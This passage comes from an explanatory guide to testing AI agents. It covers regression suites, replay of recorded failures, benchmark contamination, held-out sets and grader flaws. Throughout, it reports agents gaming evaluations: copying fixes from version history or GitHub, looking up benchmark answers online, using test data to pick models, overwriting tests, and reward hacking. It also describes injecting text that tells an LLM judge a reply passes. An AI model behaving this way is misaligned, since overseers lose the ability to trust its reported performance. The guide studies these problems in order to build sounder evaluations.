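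| Reply check (LLM judge) | Does the agent tell Dana that the refund is $60 and covers only the jacket? Yes, no or unknown. |
| Recorded but not graded | Number of turns, tokens used, and tool calls that the system refused. |
| Reference solution | Ask for the email address and postcode; verify them; look up the order; read the policy; refund $60 to the original card; tell Dana. |

Several details help the task catch the original mistake. The whole order costs $85, so the $100 limit won't stop an agent that refunds all of it. The second customer's order reveals an agent that searches for "jacket" and refunds the first match. The test also sets the clock to a fixed date. Otherwise the 30-day return period would run out, and a good agent would start failing the task a few weeks after the team wrote it.

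The ban on temporary overpayment is needed because an agent could refund Dana $85, notice the error and take $25 back. If the database stores only the final amount, the outcome looks correct, but Dana's bank statement shows two puzzling transactions. This is the same kind of problem as the withdrawn permissions that Wang and colleagues describe.

Before adding the task to the suite, the team runs the reference solution and several altered copies of it. In one copy the agent refunds $85, in another it pays before verifying Dana, and in a third it announces a refund that it never made. All three must fail, but a copy that reads the policy first must pass. The team then writes the opposite task by changing one fact, so that the warehouse hasn't received the jacket and the agent must leave the refund table unchanged and explain that Dana has to wait.

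### Stubs and live runs

A full run of this task needs a live model for the agent, another to play Dana and a third to judge the reply. Most changes to the software don't need a full run. Kohl and colleagues arrange their tests in layers, an old practice in software engineering. Tests of single components, which use few resources, run first, followed by tests of how the components work together and then tests of the complete agent. If a layer fails, the later ones don't run.

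In the cheaper layers, a stub (a scripted stand-in) replaces the model. The refund team can script a stub to request a $150 refund, then check that the harness passes the request to an employee. This test is free and takes a fraction of a second. Existing suites leave much of the harness code untested.

Stubbed tests don't test the model's decisions, so the suite also needs live tests. Red Hat recommends running stubbed tests on every proposed change and live tests each night, because live tests are too slow and expensive to run on every change.

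A test can also combine stubs with a live model. At BMW, Kohl and colleagues tested an agent that helps drivers. Prepared replies took the conversation through a greeting and a vehicle diagnosis. The live model then took over when the driver asked for winter tyres, and the test checked that it booked the right appointment. This lets a test reach a late point in a conversation without relying on the model to get there by chance. Kohl and colleagues report faster diagnosis of faults, but their only evidence is their developers' impressions, and they say a proper comparison would need a large study.

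### Replaying recorded failures

A third kind of test, between stubs and live runs, reuses the recording of a real failure. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) present a tool that does this with a method they call cut-point replay. Suppose that, before the shop had a spending limit, the agent mistook order number 7315 for an amount and asked the payment tool to refund $7,315, and the tool paid.

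To use Chronicle, developers mark each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. While the agent runs, Chronicle saves the input and output at each point. The recording of the bad refund therefore contains a model call, a call to the payment tool and a second model call to tell the customer about the refund.

A developer then adds the $100 limit to the payment tool and chooses which points to run again. Chronicle serves the first model call from the recording, so the tool receives the same request for $7,315 as in the original run. The new payment tool runs for real, in a sandbox, and should refuse the payment. The second model call also runs live, because the model now has to explain a refusal. The test passes if the tool refused the payment. The team saves the recording and the test with its code, and runs the test against the recording after every later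 change.

If Chronicle served every step from the recording, the new code would never run, and the recorded payment tool would return "paid" whether or not the developer had added a limit. If the new code calls a recorded step more or fewer times than the original did, Chronicle stops with an error, and the team needs to make a new recording.

Chawla and Koul built a benchmark of six failures: an oversized refund, an invoice in the wrong currency, a trade that used a dollar amount as the number of shares, an email sent to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and a deleted production file. In all six cases, the cut-point test failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and a harmless edit. When they served every step from the recording, the test failed all three versions.

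They also planted 192 small faults in the repaired tools, and the cut-point tests caught 51. No test based on these recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because the recorded input either never reached the altered code or produced the same decision there. For example, changing "more than $100" to "$100 or more" makes no difference to a request for $7,315. The remaining 31 faults changed details such as a status label, but the tool still blocked the action. None of the missed faults let the recorded unsafe action through. A replay is good at preventing a repeat of one failure, but the refund team still needs ordinary tests at $100.00 and $100.01.

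The benchmark is a small demonstration. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, the repairs and the tests together, each agent takes only three steps, and the models are simulated. The tool can't record parallel tool calls, misses a change in the order of steps if their number stays the same, and runs any unmarked call live without warning. A recording can also mislead if a step depended on something outside its recorded input, such as the time of day.

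The main limitation for the refund team is that the test of the $7,315 refund would pass however badly version B's new model behaved, because the test takes its first model call from the recording. The team could instead run the model live and use recorded tool results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes doing this with past investigations of system faults, to see whether a new model reaches the same verdict from the same evidence.

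Replaying recorded responses works only while the new model makes the same calls as the old one. If version B looks up a delivery date that version A ignored, the recording contains no response to return. Kamiński and colleagues face the same problem in their benchmark, where a call missing from the record returns an error, so an agent can fail for solving the task in a valid new way. They accept this because it gives every model the same conditions. A team choosing a new model also needs a live environment, which is why Dana's task has a working database.

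### Keeping the suite current

After launch, most new tasks should come from incidents. Kohl and colleagues recommend taking the customer's messages from the transcript, writing a test that reproduces the complaint, and watching it fail before anyone tries a fix. A test that has never failed may not be testing the fault. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* treats successful attacks by the company's own testers the same way. In either case, the team should remove personal details before saving anything, as Chronicle does when it records.

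In training material for companies that use its coding agent, Anthropic describes a task that proves useful only later. An insurer instructs the agent not to write customers' requests and responses to the system log. Someone shortens the instructions and deletes that line, which looks safe because another safeguard already keeps fields marked as personal out of the log. The agent then logs an entire response, including a free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. The other safeguard doesn't block the field because it isn't marked as personal, but a task based on an earlier change to the same code fails, and the line is restored.

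Someone has to be responsible for the regression suite. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. Anthropic also advises that the team responsible for an incident should write the task for it. Red Hat makes the agent's author responsible for the expected answers, which the author should review after any change of tools, prompt or model. However, authors may adjust the expected answers to match what their agent already does. The *Risk-based test framework* calls for separate people to design and review tests. A small company can approximate this by having an engineer write the task and someone from customer support approve the expected outcome and the forbidden actions.

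Since regression tasks are supposed to pass, a perfect record is no reason to retire one. The double-refund task is worth keeping as long as the agent can pay refunds. If the suite becomes too slow, the team can run the oldest tasks weekly instead of nightly.

The team should remove a task when the shop drops the feature it covers, when another task checks the same thing better, or when experts can no longer agree on the answer. If the policy changes, the team should rewrite the task, because the old version will fail an agent that follows the new rules. Rerunning the reference solutions every month or so will find many of these cases. Kamiński and colleagues similarly repeat their reference runs on the live systems to find tasks that no longer work. Reruns can miss a policy change, though. If the shop starts charging a $5 return fee, the reference solution for Dana's jacket will still refund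 $60 and the old grader will still pass it, so whoever changes the refund policy also has to tell the owner of the suite.

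## Keeping a benchmark held out

The refund team can rerun its regression suite for years without harm, but its 200 held-out tasks lose their value if a model trains on them, if the agent can look up the answers during the test, or if the team keeps choosing whichever version scores best on them. In each case the score rises while the agent gets no better at handling new requests.

### When the model has seen the tasks

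The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of coding agents for about eighteen months. It is a subset of SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. Each task is a bug report or feature request that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The agent gets the report or request and the code as it was before the developers changed it, and must write a change that passes the developers' tests, which it can't see. Some of these tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task. In August 2024 it published 500 of the tasks that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

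By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned. The tests for one task load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the agent would have to guess.

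That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. An agent that failed all 82 and passed everything else would score 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that limit. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced the parameter.

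OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, trying different approaches over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. This shows that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but OpenAI published examples without a count, so the effect on their scores is unknown. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, cites a 2025 study in which models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark.

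On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The benchmark had also stopped distinguishing between the leading systems. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the top ten all solve the same 285 of the 500 tasks.

Some companies still publish scores. Morph (2026), which sells access to models, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95%. If that covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found faulty. It may have memorized the answers, but a strong model might also guess what a project's developers would call a function, and readers can't tell from the score which happened.

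As a replacement, OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and notes that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A repaired version followed in the autumn, and Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that Claude Opus 5 already solves 99.4% of it.

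### When the agent can look up the answer

Anthropic reported that Claude found answers in the version history left by earlier trials. Many coding benchmarks have the same weakness built in, because their tasks come from real projects where the bug has already been fixed. SWE-Bench Pro supplied each task with a version history that included the fix, which an agent could display with one ordinary command.

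*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured the effect by deleting the later history and changing nothing else. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 3.66 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.32. Opus had displayed the fix itself in only 4.67% of tasks, so the rest of its drop must have come from seeing other parts of the history or from chance.

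*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found the same leak in a multilingual version of SWE-bench, whose software removed later history from the Python projects but not from the others. Eight models repeated the 300 tasks after that history was properly removed. None scored higher than before, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

Deleting the version history doesn't hide the fix from an agent that can find the project on the web. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes web search and the version history as two routes to the same fix. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks. The model could evidently have solved about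 two-thirds of the copied tasks by itself, so a count of copied answers overstates how much copying raised the score.

Agents that research questions online can look up the benchmark itself. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They used language models to help inspect the logs and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task.

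Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for such leaks on six sets of medical questions. The worst affected was an older set called MedMCQA, where the agent could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set.

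The estimate of the damage, up to 4%, is less secure. It matches a comparison on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark. The main agent tested scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches returned no benchmark-related pages. The comparison assumes that the two groups are equally hard, and with so few questions the gap could easily be due to chance. On two of the other question sets, the agent did better on the questions without such pages, perhaps because it searched more on questions it found difficult.

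The refund team could create the same leak by accident. It writes its held-out tasks from real requests, so someone might load the test database with a recent copy of the shop's records. Those records would include the refund an employee eventually paid, perhaps with a note explaining why. To prevent this, the team has to restore each order to the state it was in when the customer wrote in.

### When the team picks the highest score

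A held-out set can also become less reliable with repeated use, even without a leak. Suppose the refund team writes 20 prompts for version B, each of which would handle 90% of ordinary refund requests correctly. The team scores each prompt once on the 200 held-out tasks and keeps the one with the highest score.

Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the 20 scores scatter around 90%. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which here is about 4 points. The team will therefore typically announce a score of about 94% for an agent whose true rate is 90%. If version A has a true rate of 92% and scored 92%, the team will replace it with a worse agent and record an improvement.

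The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 2.5 points for the best of five prompts to about 5 for the best of 100. A larger test reduces it. With 1,000 tasks, the excess for the best of 20 prompts is only about 1.8 points. Abandoned prompts count as attempts, so readers can't properly interpret the winning score unless the team also reports how many prompts it tried.

Every prompt is tested on the same 200 tasks, so the scores are not quite independent, although all these figures assume they are. If nearly all the prompts fail certain tasks, the scores rise and fall together and the highest one stands out less. With a correlation of ρ between the scores, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 4 points to about 2.8. However, the calculation covers only a team that looks at scores. An engineer who reads the failed tasks and rewrites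 the prompt to fix them can inflate the result much further.

Rerunning the winning prompt on the same tasks helps only if its luck came from random variation between trials. A prompt that happens to suit these 200 tasks will score well on them every time. To keep this from inflating the held-out score, the team chooses among the prompts using its tuning tasks and runs only the winner on the held-out set.

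Morph reports that in September 2026, someone who had submitted a SWE-Bench Pro result of 570 out of 731 asked Scale not to publish it. The submitter said the run was not a held-out test because seven of the solutions came after earlier failures on the same tasks, and 371 entries contained traces of later versions of the projects or of public tests. Few submitters are likely to disclose such problems.

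Agents that improve other software can misuse held-out data without a person noticing. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data for published scientific models and asked them to improve the models. The agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 pilot tasks, and one method was using test data to choose between models. The researchers then kept the test data away from the working agent, had a second agent do the final scoring, and had a third inspect the logs. The inspectors, which had caught every known case from the pilot, flagged no runs under these rules.

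### Limiting what each score reveals

Two 2015 papers on machine learning in general describe methods for using a held-out set many times. Both methods reduce the information the developer gets from each use.

In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues place a program between the developer and the held-out data. When the developer requests a prompt's score, the program compares the prompt's scores on the tuning tasks and the held-out tasks. If the two are close, it returns the tuning score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. It also adds noise to the threshold so that the developer can't work out individual results by asking repeatedly.

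With a threshold of 4 points, the program would normally return 93% for a prompt that scores 93% on the tuning tasks and 91% on the held-out ones. A prompt that contains solutions to the tuning tasks might score 99% and 88%, and the program would return something near 88%. The developer learns that the prompt has overfitted, but learns little about which tasks it failed. When the budget runs out, the team needs a new held-out set.

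Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* addresses the narrower case of a public leaderboard. The organiser publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again. This defeats a known trick, in which an entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score slightly above average and combines them into an entry with a misleadingly high score.

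Both methods work best with far more data than an agent team has. The Ladder's guaranteed error is proportional to the cube root of ln(*kn*)/*n*, for *k* submissions and *n* test cases. With 20 prompts and 200 tasks, that expression comes to about 0.35, or 35 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 2 points would take more than two million tasks. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the method may do better in practice, but the refund team would still have trouble choosing a step size. Equally good prompts often differ by 2 or 3 points through luck, so a small step would accept some prompts that were only lucky, while an 8-point step would hide almost any real improvement.

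Agent teams don't appear to use either method. Three-quarters of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark. The makers of public benchmarks mostly hide the tasks or replace them. A small team can still apply the main idea by running the held-out set only for release candidates, showing developers the total but not the individual results, and logging every run.

### How different the held-out tasks should be

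A held-out set can stay secret and still be too similar to the tasks the developers worked on. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is claimed to be, the more its held-out tasks must differ from those used in development. They distinguish four levels of generality and count how many of 33 agent benchmarks have a suitable held-out set for their level.

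| What the benchmark is meant to cover | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in many fields | Whole fields | 0 of 3 |

Twenty-five of the 33 fell short, and 17 of those had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. The count was generous, since a stated plan to add a suitable set was enough to pass. It also required judgment, because many benchmark developers hadn't made clear how general their test was meant to be.

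WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of six websites and two simple tools, shows why the level matters. If it is a test of those particular tasks, the held-out set should include redesigned versions of the sites, which would expose hand-written routines like STeP's. If it is a test of web browsing in general, the set should include tasks on websites the developers have never seen, where such routines would be useless. WebArena held out neither redesigned sites nor unseen ones.

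The refund agent does one job under changing conditions, so the team's 200 tasks should include some that differ from anything in the tuning set, such as refunds for a new product line or under a revised returns policy. To advertise the agent as handling customer support in general, the shop would have to hold out whole kinds of request, such as address changes. A software company selling the agent to other businesses would have to hold out all the tasks from some shops.

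The paper first appeared in 2024 and was published in a journal in May 2025, so its count describes an early generation of benchmarks. Some newer ones do better. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) sets aside 858 private tasks from 12 projects that don't appear in the public set, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. Kapoor and colleagues consider overfitting by developers the greater danger. That view is harder to defend now that models can recite benchmark solutions and agents look them up, although a small team with its own private tasks should probably still worry most about overfitting.

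### How far scores fall on private or new tasks

SWE-Bench Pro gives the most direct comparison, because Scale also runs models on 276 private tasks built from code it bought from start-ups. According to Morph's copy of Scale's leaderboards from September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% and 43.4%. Both gaps are too large to be chance, and each model was run with the same type of harness on both sets. Claude Opus 4.6 had a smaller gap, 51.9% to 47.1%, which is within the margin of error, and its two scores come from different harnesses.

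The gaps don't measure contamination alone. The private tasks in this comparison come from companies' code, which may be harder than the code in the public set, and GPT-5.4 could have gained about three points on the public set from the version history. A separate set of 858 private tasks would make a cleaner comparison because Deng and colleagues built it to mirror the public one, but they were keeping it for later checks.

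Older figures from the same benchmark are even harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the private ones. But Scale Labs had earlier reported only 23.3% for GPT-5 on the public tasks, so much of the 26-point gap probably came from a change in how Scale ran the agent. In the earlier report, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones.

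Another approach is to use tasks that appeared after the model's training ended. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists results on one such collection. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 52.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 43.8%, whereas Anthropic reported 80.8% and 80.9% for them on SWE-bench Verified. The lower scores could be due to harder tasks or a different harness. The nine-point gap between the models on the new tasks is more relevant to anyone choosing between them, since their SWE-bench Verified scores were nearly identical.

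### Choosing a remedy

No single remedy deals with all three causes of wear.

| Remedy | Training on the tasks | Looking up answers | Picking the best score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private set | Prevents it until the tasks leak | Helps if the environment contains no answers | No help | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks |
| Set run by a third party | Same as a private set | Same as a private set | Helps if submissions are limited | The third party may not know the job |
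| Tasks newer than the model | Prevents it for that model | No help once answers are online | Helps only if each batch is new | Difficulty varies between batches |
| Regenerated variants | Partial | Partial | Partial | Variants share the original's structure |
| Limits on queries | No help | No help | Helps | Developers get less feedback |
| Fresh audit set | Prevents it if private | Helps if the environment contains no answers | Prevents it for one use | Someone must write new tasks |

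The tasks in a held-out benchmark must actually be kept secret. Deng and colleagues took the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro from projects whose licences impose conditions on reuse, hoping to discourage companies from training on them. When OpenAI probed models for SWE-Bench Pro tasks, it found some signs of contamination, though fewer and milder than for SWE-bench Verified. For benchmarks that must be public, OpenAI suggests password protection and canary strings, which are unique markers that let a model developer find the tasks in its training data and remove them. The refund team can keep its tasks off the web, but it sends all of them to its model provider whenever it runs the test, so it should check that its contract stops the provider from training on them.

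A third party is most useful when buyers want to compare products, because a seller has an incentive to try 20 versions and publish only the best result. It is less useful for an in-house agent, because an outside tester is unlikely to know a shop's own rules, such as whether it refunds opened boxes.

The refund team can write new tasks easily because it receives fresh requests every day. A model can't have trained on tasks written after it, but the team needs another batch when it moves to a newer model. Generating variants of existing tasks is even easier. A program can turn Dana's $60 jacket into Omar's $45 lamp, which catches an agent that has memorised the answer, although a prompt written specifically for orders with two items and one return can still pass.

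The team can use an audit set to check whether scores on its ordinary held-out set are still reliable. It might set aside 100 additional tasks and leave them unused for a year. If the agent then scores 95% on the ordinary set and 80% on the audit set, and the two sets are about equally hard, the ordinary score has become misleading. A smaller gap would be weak evidence, since a score of 90% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

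### Why a team needs both sets

A regression suite has to stay the same. If version A passed the double-refund task and version B fails it, the team can attribute the failure to the agent only if the task hasn't changed. Reusing the suite does little harm, because nobody treats its score as an estimate of how the agent handles ordinary requests.

A held-out set provides that estimate, but each decision based on it makes the estimate a little less reliable. If two equally good versions have independent scores, the higher score overstates that version's performance by about 1.2 points on average. The team therefore has to replace the tasks from time to time, after which new scores are no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. A fall from 94% to 91% may mean only that the new tasks are harder, so the team should run both the live version and the candidate on them. The team can move the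 old tasks to the tuning set, and should add any that exposed a real mistake to the regression suite after fixing the mistake.

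## Checking that the score means what it is taken to mean

Secret, newly written tasks can still produce a misleading score. An agent may pass a task without having the ability the task was meant to test, or a grader may pass a trial in which the agent did the job incorrectly. Both faults occur in some of the best-known agent benchmarks, whose developers probably spent far longer on them than the refund team will spend on its 250 tasks.

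### Faults in tasks and in graders

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two conditions that a benchmark must meet. The first, task validity, holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Dana's jacket task lacks task validity if an agent can pass it without looking up the order. The second, outcome validity, holds when a passing grade means that the agent did the task. The jacket task lacks outcome validity if the grader passes an agent that refunded the scarf.

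The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers, for example, whether the agent can access the answers, whether the grader detects changes to things the agent should have left alone, and whether anyone has compared an LLM judge with human graders. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting of results.

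| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | In 38% of tasks, the grader checks only that the database hasn't changed | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
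| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and an LLM judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

These effects are not comparable. The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are what a useless agent could score, and a real agent's score may contain little or no such inflation. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining programs that an agent had written, so it describes an error that occurred. The OSWorld figure of 28% is the share of tasks that were broken (13 of 46), so it is right only if the agent would have passed all of them after repair.

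The τ-bench flaw is the most relevant to the refund team. Some of the airline tasks contain requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that says and does nothing leaves the database in the same state as one that correctly refuses, so it passes. On the airline tasks, this silent agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Checking the agent's reply as well as the database fixes the flaw. The refund team already does this in the opposite version of Dana's task, where no refund is due yet.

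Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can break into web applications. In one kind of attack, the intruder makes the database pause with a SLEEP command and infers its contents from the delays. The grader checked the database log for a SLEEP clause, so an agent could pass by writing one anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. In another kind of attack, agents passed so consistently during trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that the agents could reach the target server directly through a shared network. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

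### Scores that come out too low

Grading errors can also hide ability. CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and then, within about two weeks, 95%. The benchmark's developers break down the increase in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Replacing their agent harness with Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting tasks and grades raised it to 95%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from the harness, although Anthropic presents the gain mainly as the result of fixing bad grading.

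The change of harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62% but lowered the older Claude Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. A buyer comparing the two Opus models would have preferred the older one with the first harness but the newer one, by a wide margin, with the second. The developers aren't sure why, but they suggest that the newer models may be tuned to work with Claude Code, or that detailed instructions written for weaker models hinder stronger ones. The refund team could have the same problem if it ran version B's model with version A's prompt. The prompt might then lower the score, and the team would reject a good model.

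Some of the grading errors in CORE-Bench came from rounding. The developers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their results. If all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation. The developers checked the answers to eight tasks by hand and marked them all correct, and they removed one task because its dataset was no longer online.

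Hardly anyone noticed these faults when the benchmark was new, because the best agents scored about 20% and most failures were real. As an agent improves, grading errors make up a larger share of its remaining failures, so a team needs to recheck its graders after a large gain. It should review passes as well as failures, because reviewing only failures can only raise the score. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the automatic score of 77.78% beside the hand-checked 95.5%. No other entry has a hand-checked score, so only the automatic score can be compared fairly with the rest.

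A grader can even reward an agent for ignoring its instructions. The non-profit research group METR estimates AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, the instructions for some of METR's tasks were to improve a result until it reached a stated score, but the grader required a higher one, so a model that stopped at the target as instructed failed, while one that kept going passed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a later revision of the task suite that removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or the task was easy to game.

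Some grading questions have no technical answer. According to a July 2026 report in eWeek, a technology news site, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is outside the range where METR trusts its test. More trials wouldn't have narrowed this gap. The people running a test have to decide what counts as success, preferably before they see the results.

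### Shortcuts that current agents leave alone

A team that has read the transcripts and found no cheating still has reason to doubt the score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited all 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering problems, and found that 24 offered a way to earn the score without the intended ability. In 11 of these the weakness was in the scoring procedure, in eight the agent could read something it should have had to work out, in four the answer was public, and in one the test data followed a predictable pattern.

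The researchers ask separately whether a shortcut exists, whether the agent used it, and whether it inflated the score. In one AutoLab task, the agent must write a fast program for combining two tables of data. The expected number of matches and a checksum were in a folder the agent could read, so it could have returned them immediately, but it wrote a genuine program. In a second task, the agent must sort 50 million numbers quickly, and the harness times the program five times on identical data. A program could save its first answer and return it four more times, but the agent again wrote a genuine one. In a third task, the agent had to find an efficient procedure for sorting 16 items. It supplied a published solution and received full marks without searching for one itself.

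The paper's abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, which is more than the detailed audit supports. The 24 tasks behind that figure all had a shortcut, but in at least two of them the agent did the work without using it. The classification may also contain errors. On 53 hand-labelled runs from another benchmark, the researchers' LLM judge correctly flagged 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest ones.

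A shortcut that an agent has not yet used is a particular danger in regression testing. Suppose version A ignores a file containing the expected refunds, but version B's model is more inclined to explore and reads it. The score goes up, and the team records an improvement. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to the tasks, agent, harness or scorer, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

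Where they had a suitable comparison, the researchers measured how much a shortcut raised the score by subtracting the score without it. They had deliberately built an exploit into one task, which asks for a method that works out cause and effect from data. The data listed causes before their effects, and assuming this order raised a method's score from 0.018 to 0.639. In another benchmark, an agent that wasn't trying to cheat read a book chapter, stopped without writing the requested summary, and received a perfect score because the scoring code gave full credit to an empty submission.

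### Probes for the refund team

The simplest way to look for such faults is to run agents that should fail. An agent that does nothing takes minutes to write. If 180 of the 200 held-out tasks call for a refund and the grader checks only the refund table, this agent passes the other 20 and scores 10%, which looks harmless. An agent that always issues a refund would score 90%. The team needs to run both because each exposes a different kind of easy pass.

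It is better to keep the realistic mix of tasks and report separate scores for those in which a refund is right and those in which it is wrong. The agent that always pays then scores 100% on the first group and zero on the second, which makes its failure obvious. The team could instead balance the set by adding tasks in which a refund is wrong, but the total would no longer estimate performance on ordinary requests.

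The score of an agent that answers at random shows how much of another agent's score luck could explain. Dana's order contains a jacket and a scarf, so an agent that has verified Dana's identity can refund the jacket, the scarf, both or neither. Choosing among these options at random passes a quarter of the time. If that held for every task, a score of 25% would indicate no ability, and a score of 94% would be (0.94 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 92%, of the way from random choice to a perfect score. The correction is small for a good agent, but a single pass on a task with two plausible answers is weak evidence of ability.

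A related probe is to submit a reply that lists every possible answer. Some τ-bench tasks accepted any reply that contained the right text, so an agent could pass them by printing the whole database. Similarly, a refund reply that mentions $25, $60 and $85 would pass a check that only searches for "$60". The team should also vary incidental details of the tasks. If the returned item always comes first in the order, an agent that refunds the first item will pass every partial return.

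The most demanding check is to deliberately try to pass the tests without doing the work. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password, replacing each test with one that always passes. The refund team should ask someone who didn't build the test, or another agent, to attack it with exactly the refund agent's tools and permissions. The attacker might try to write to the refund table directly, find the file of expected outcomes, or add a sentence to the reply telling the judge that the reply meets every requirement.

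Ordinary results can also reveal faults in a benchmark. Anthropic finds that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. Zhu and colleagues add that an agent that passes only the hard tasks may have found a shortcut. In either case, someone has to read the transcripts. AI reviewers can help, but they may miss graders that are too lenient. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers judged inadequate tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The engineers looked only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither figure includes faults in the other 445.

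### The LLM judge as a measuring instrument

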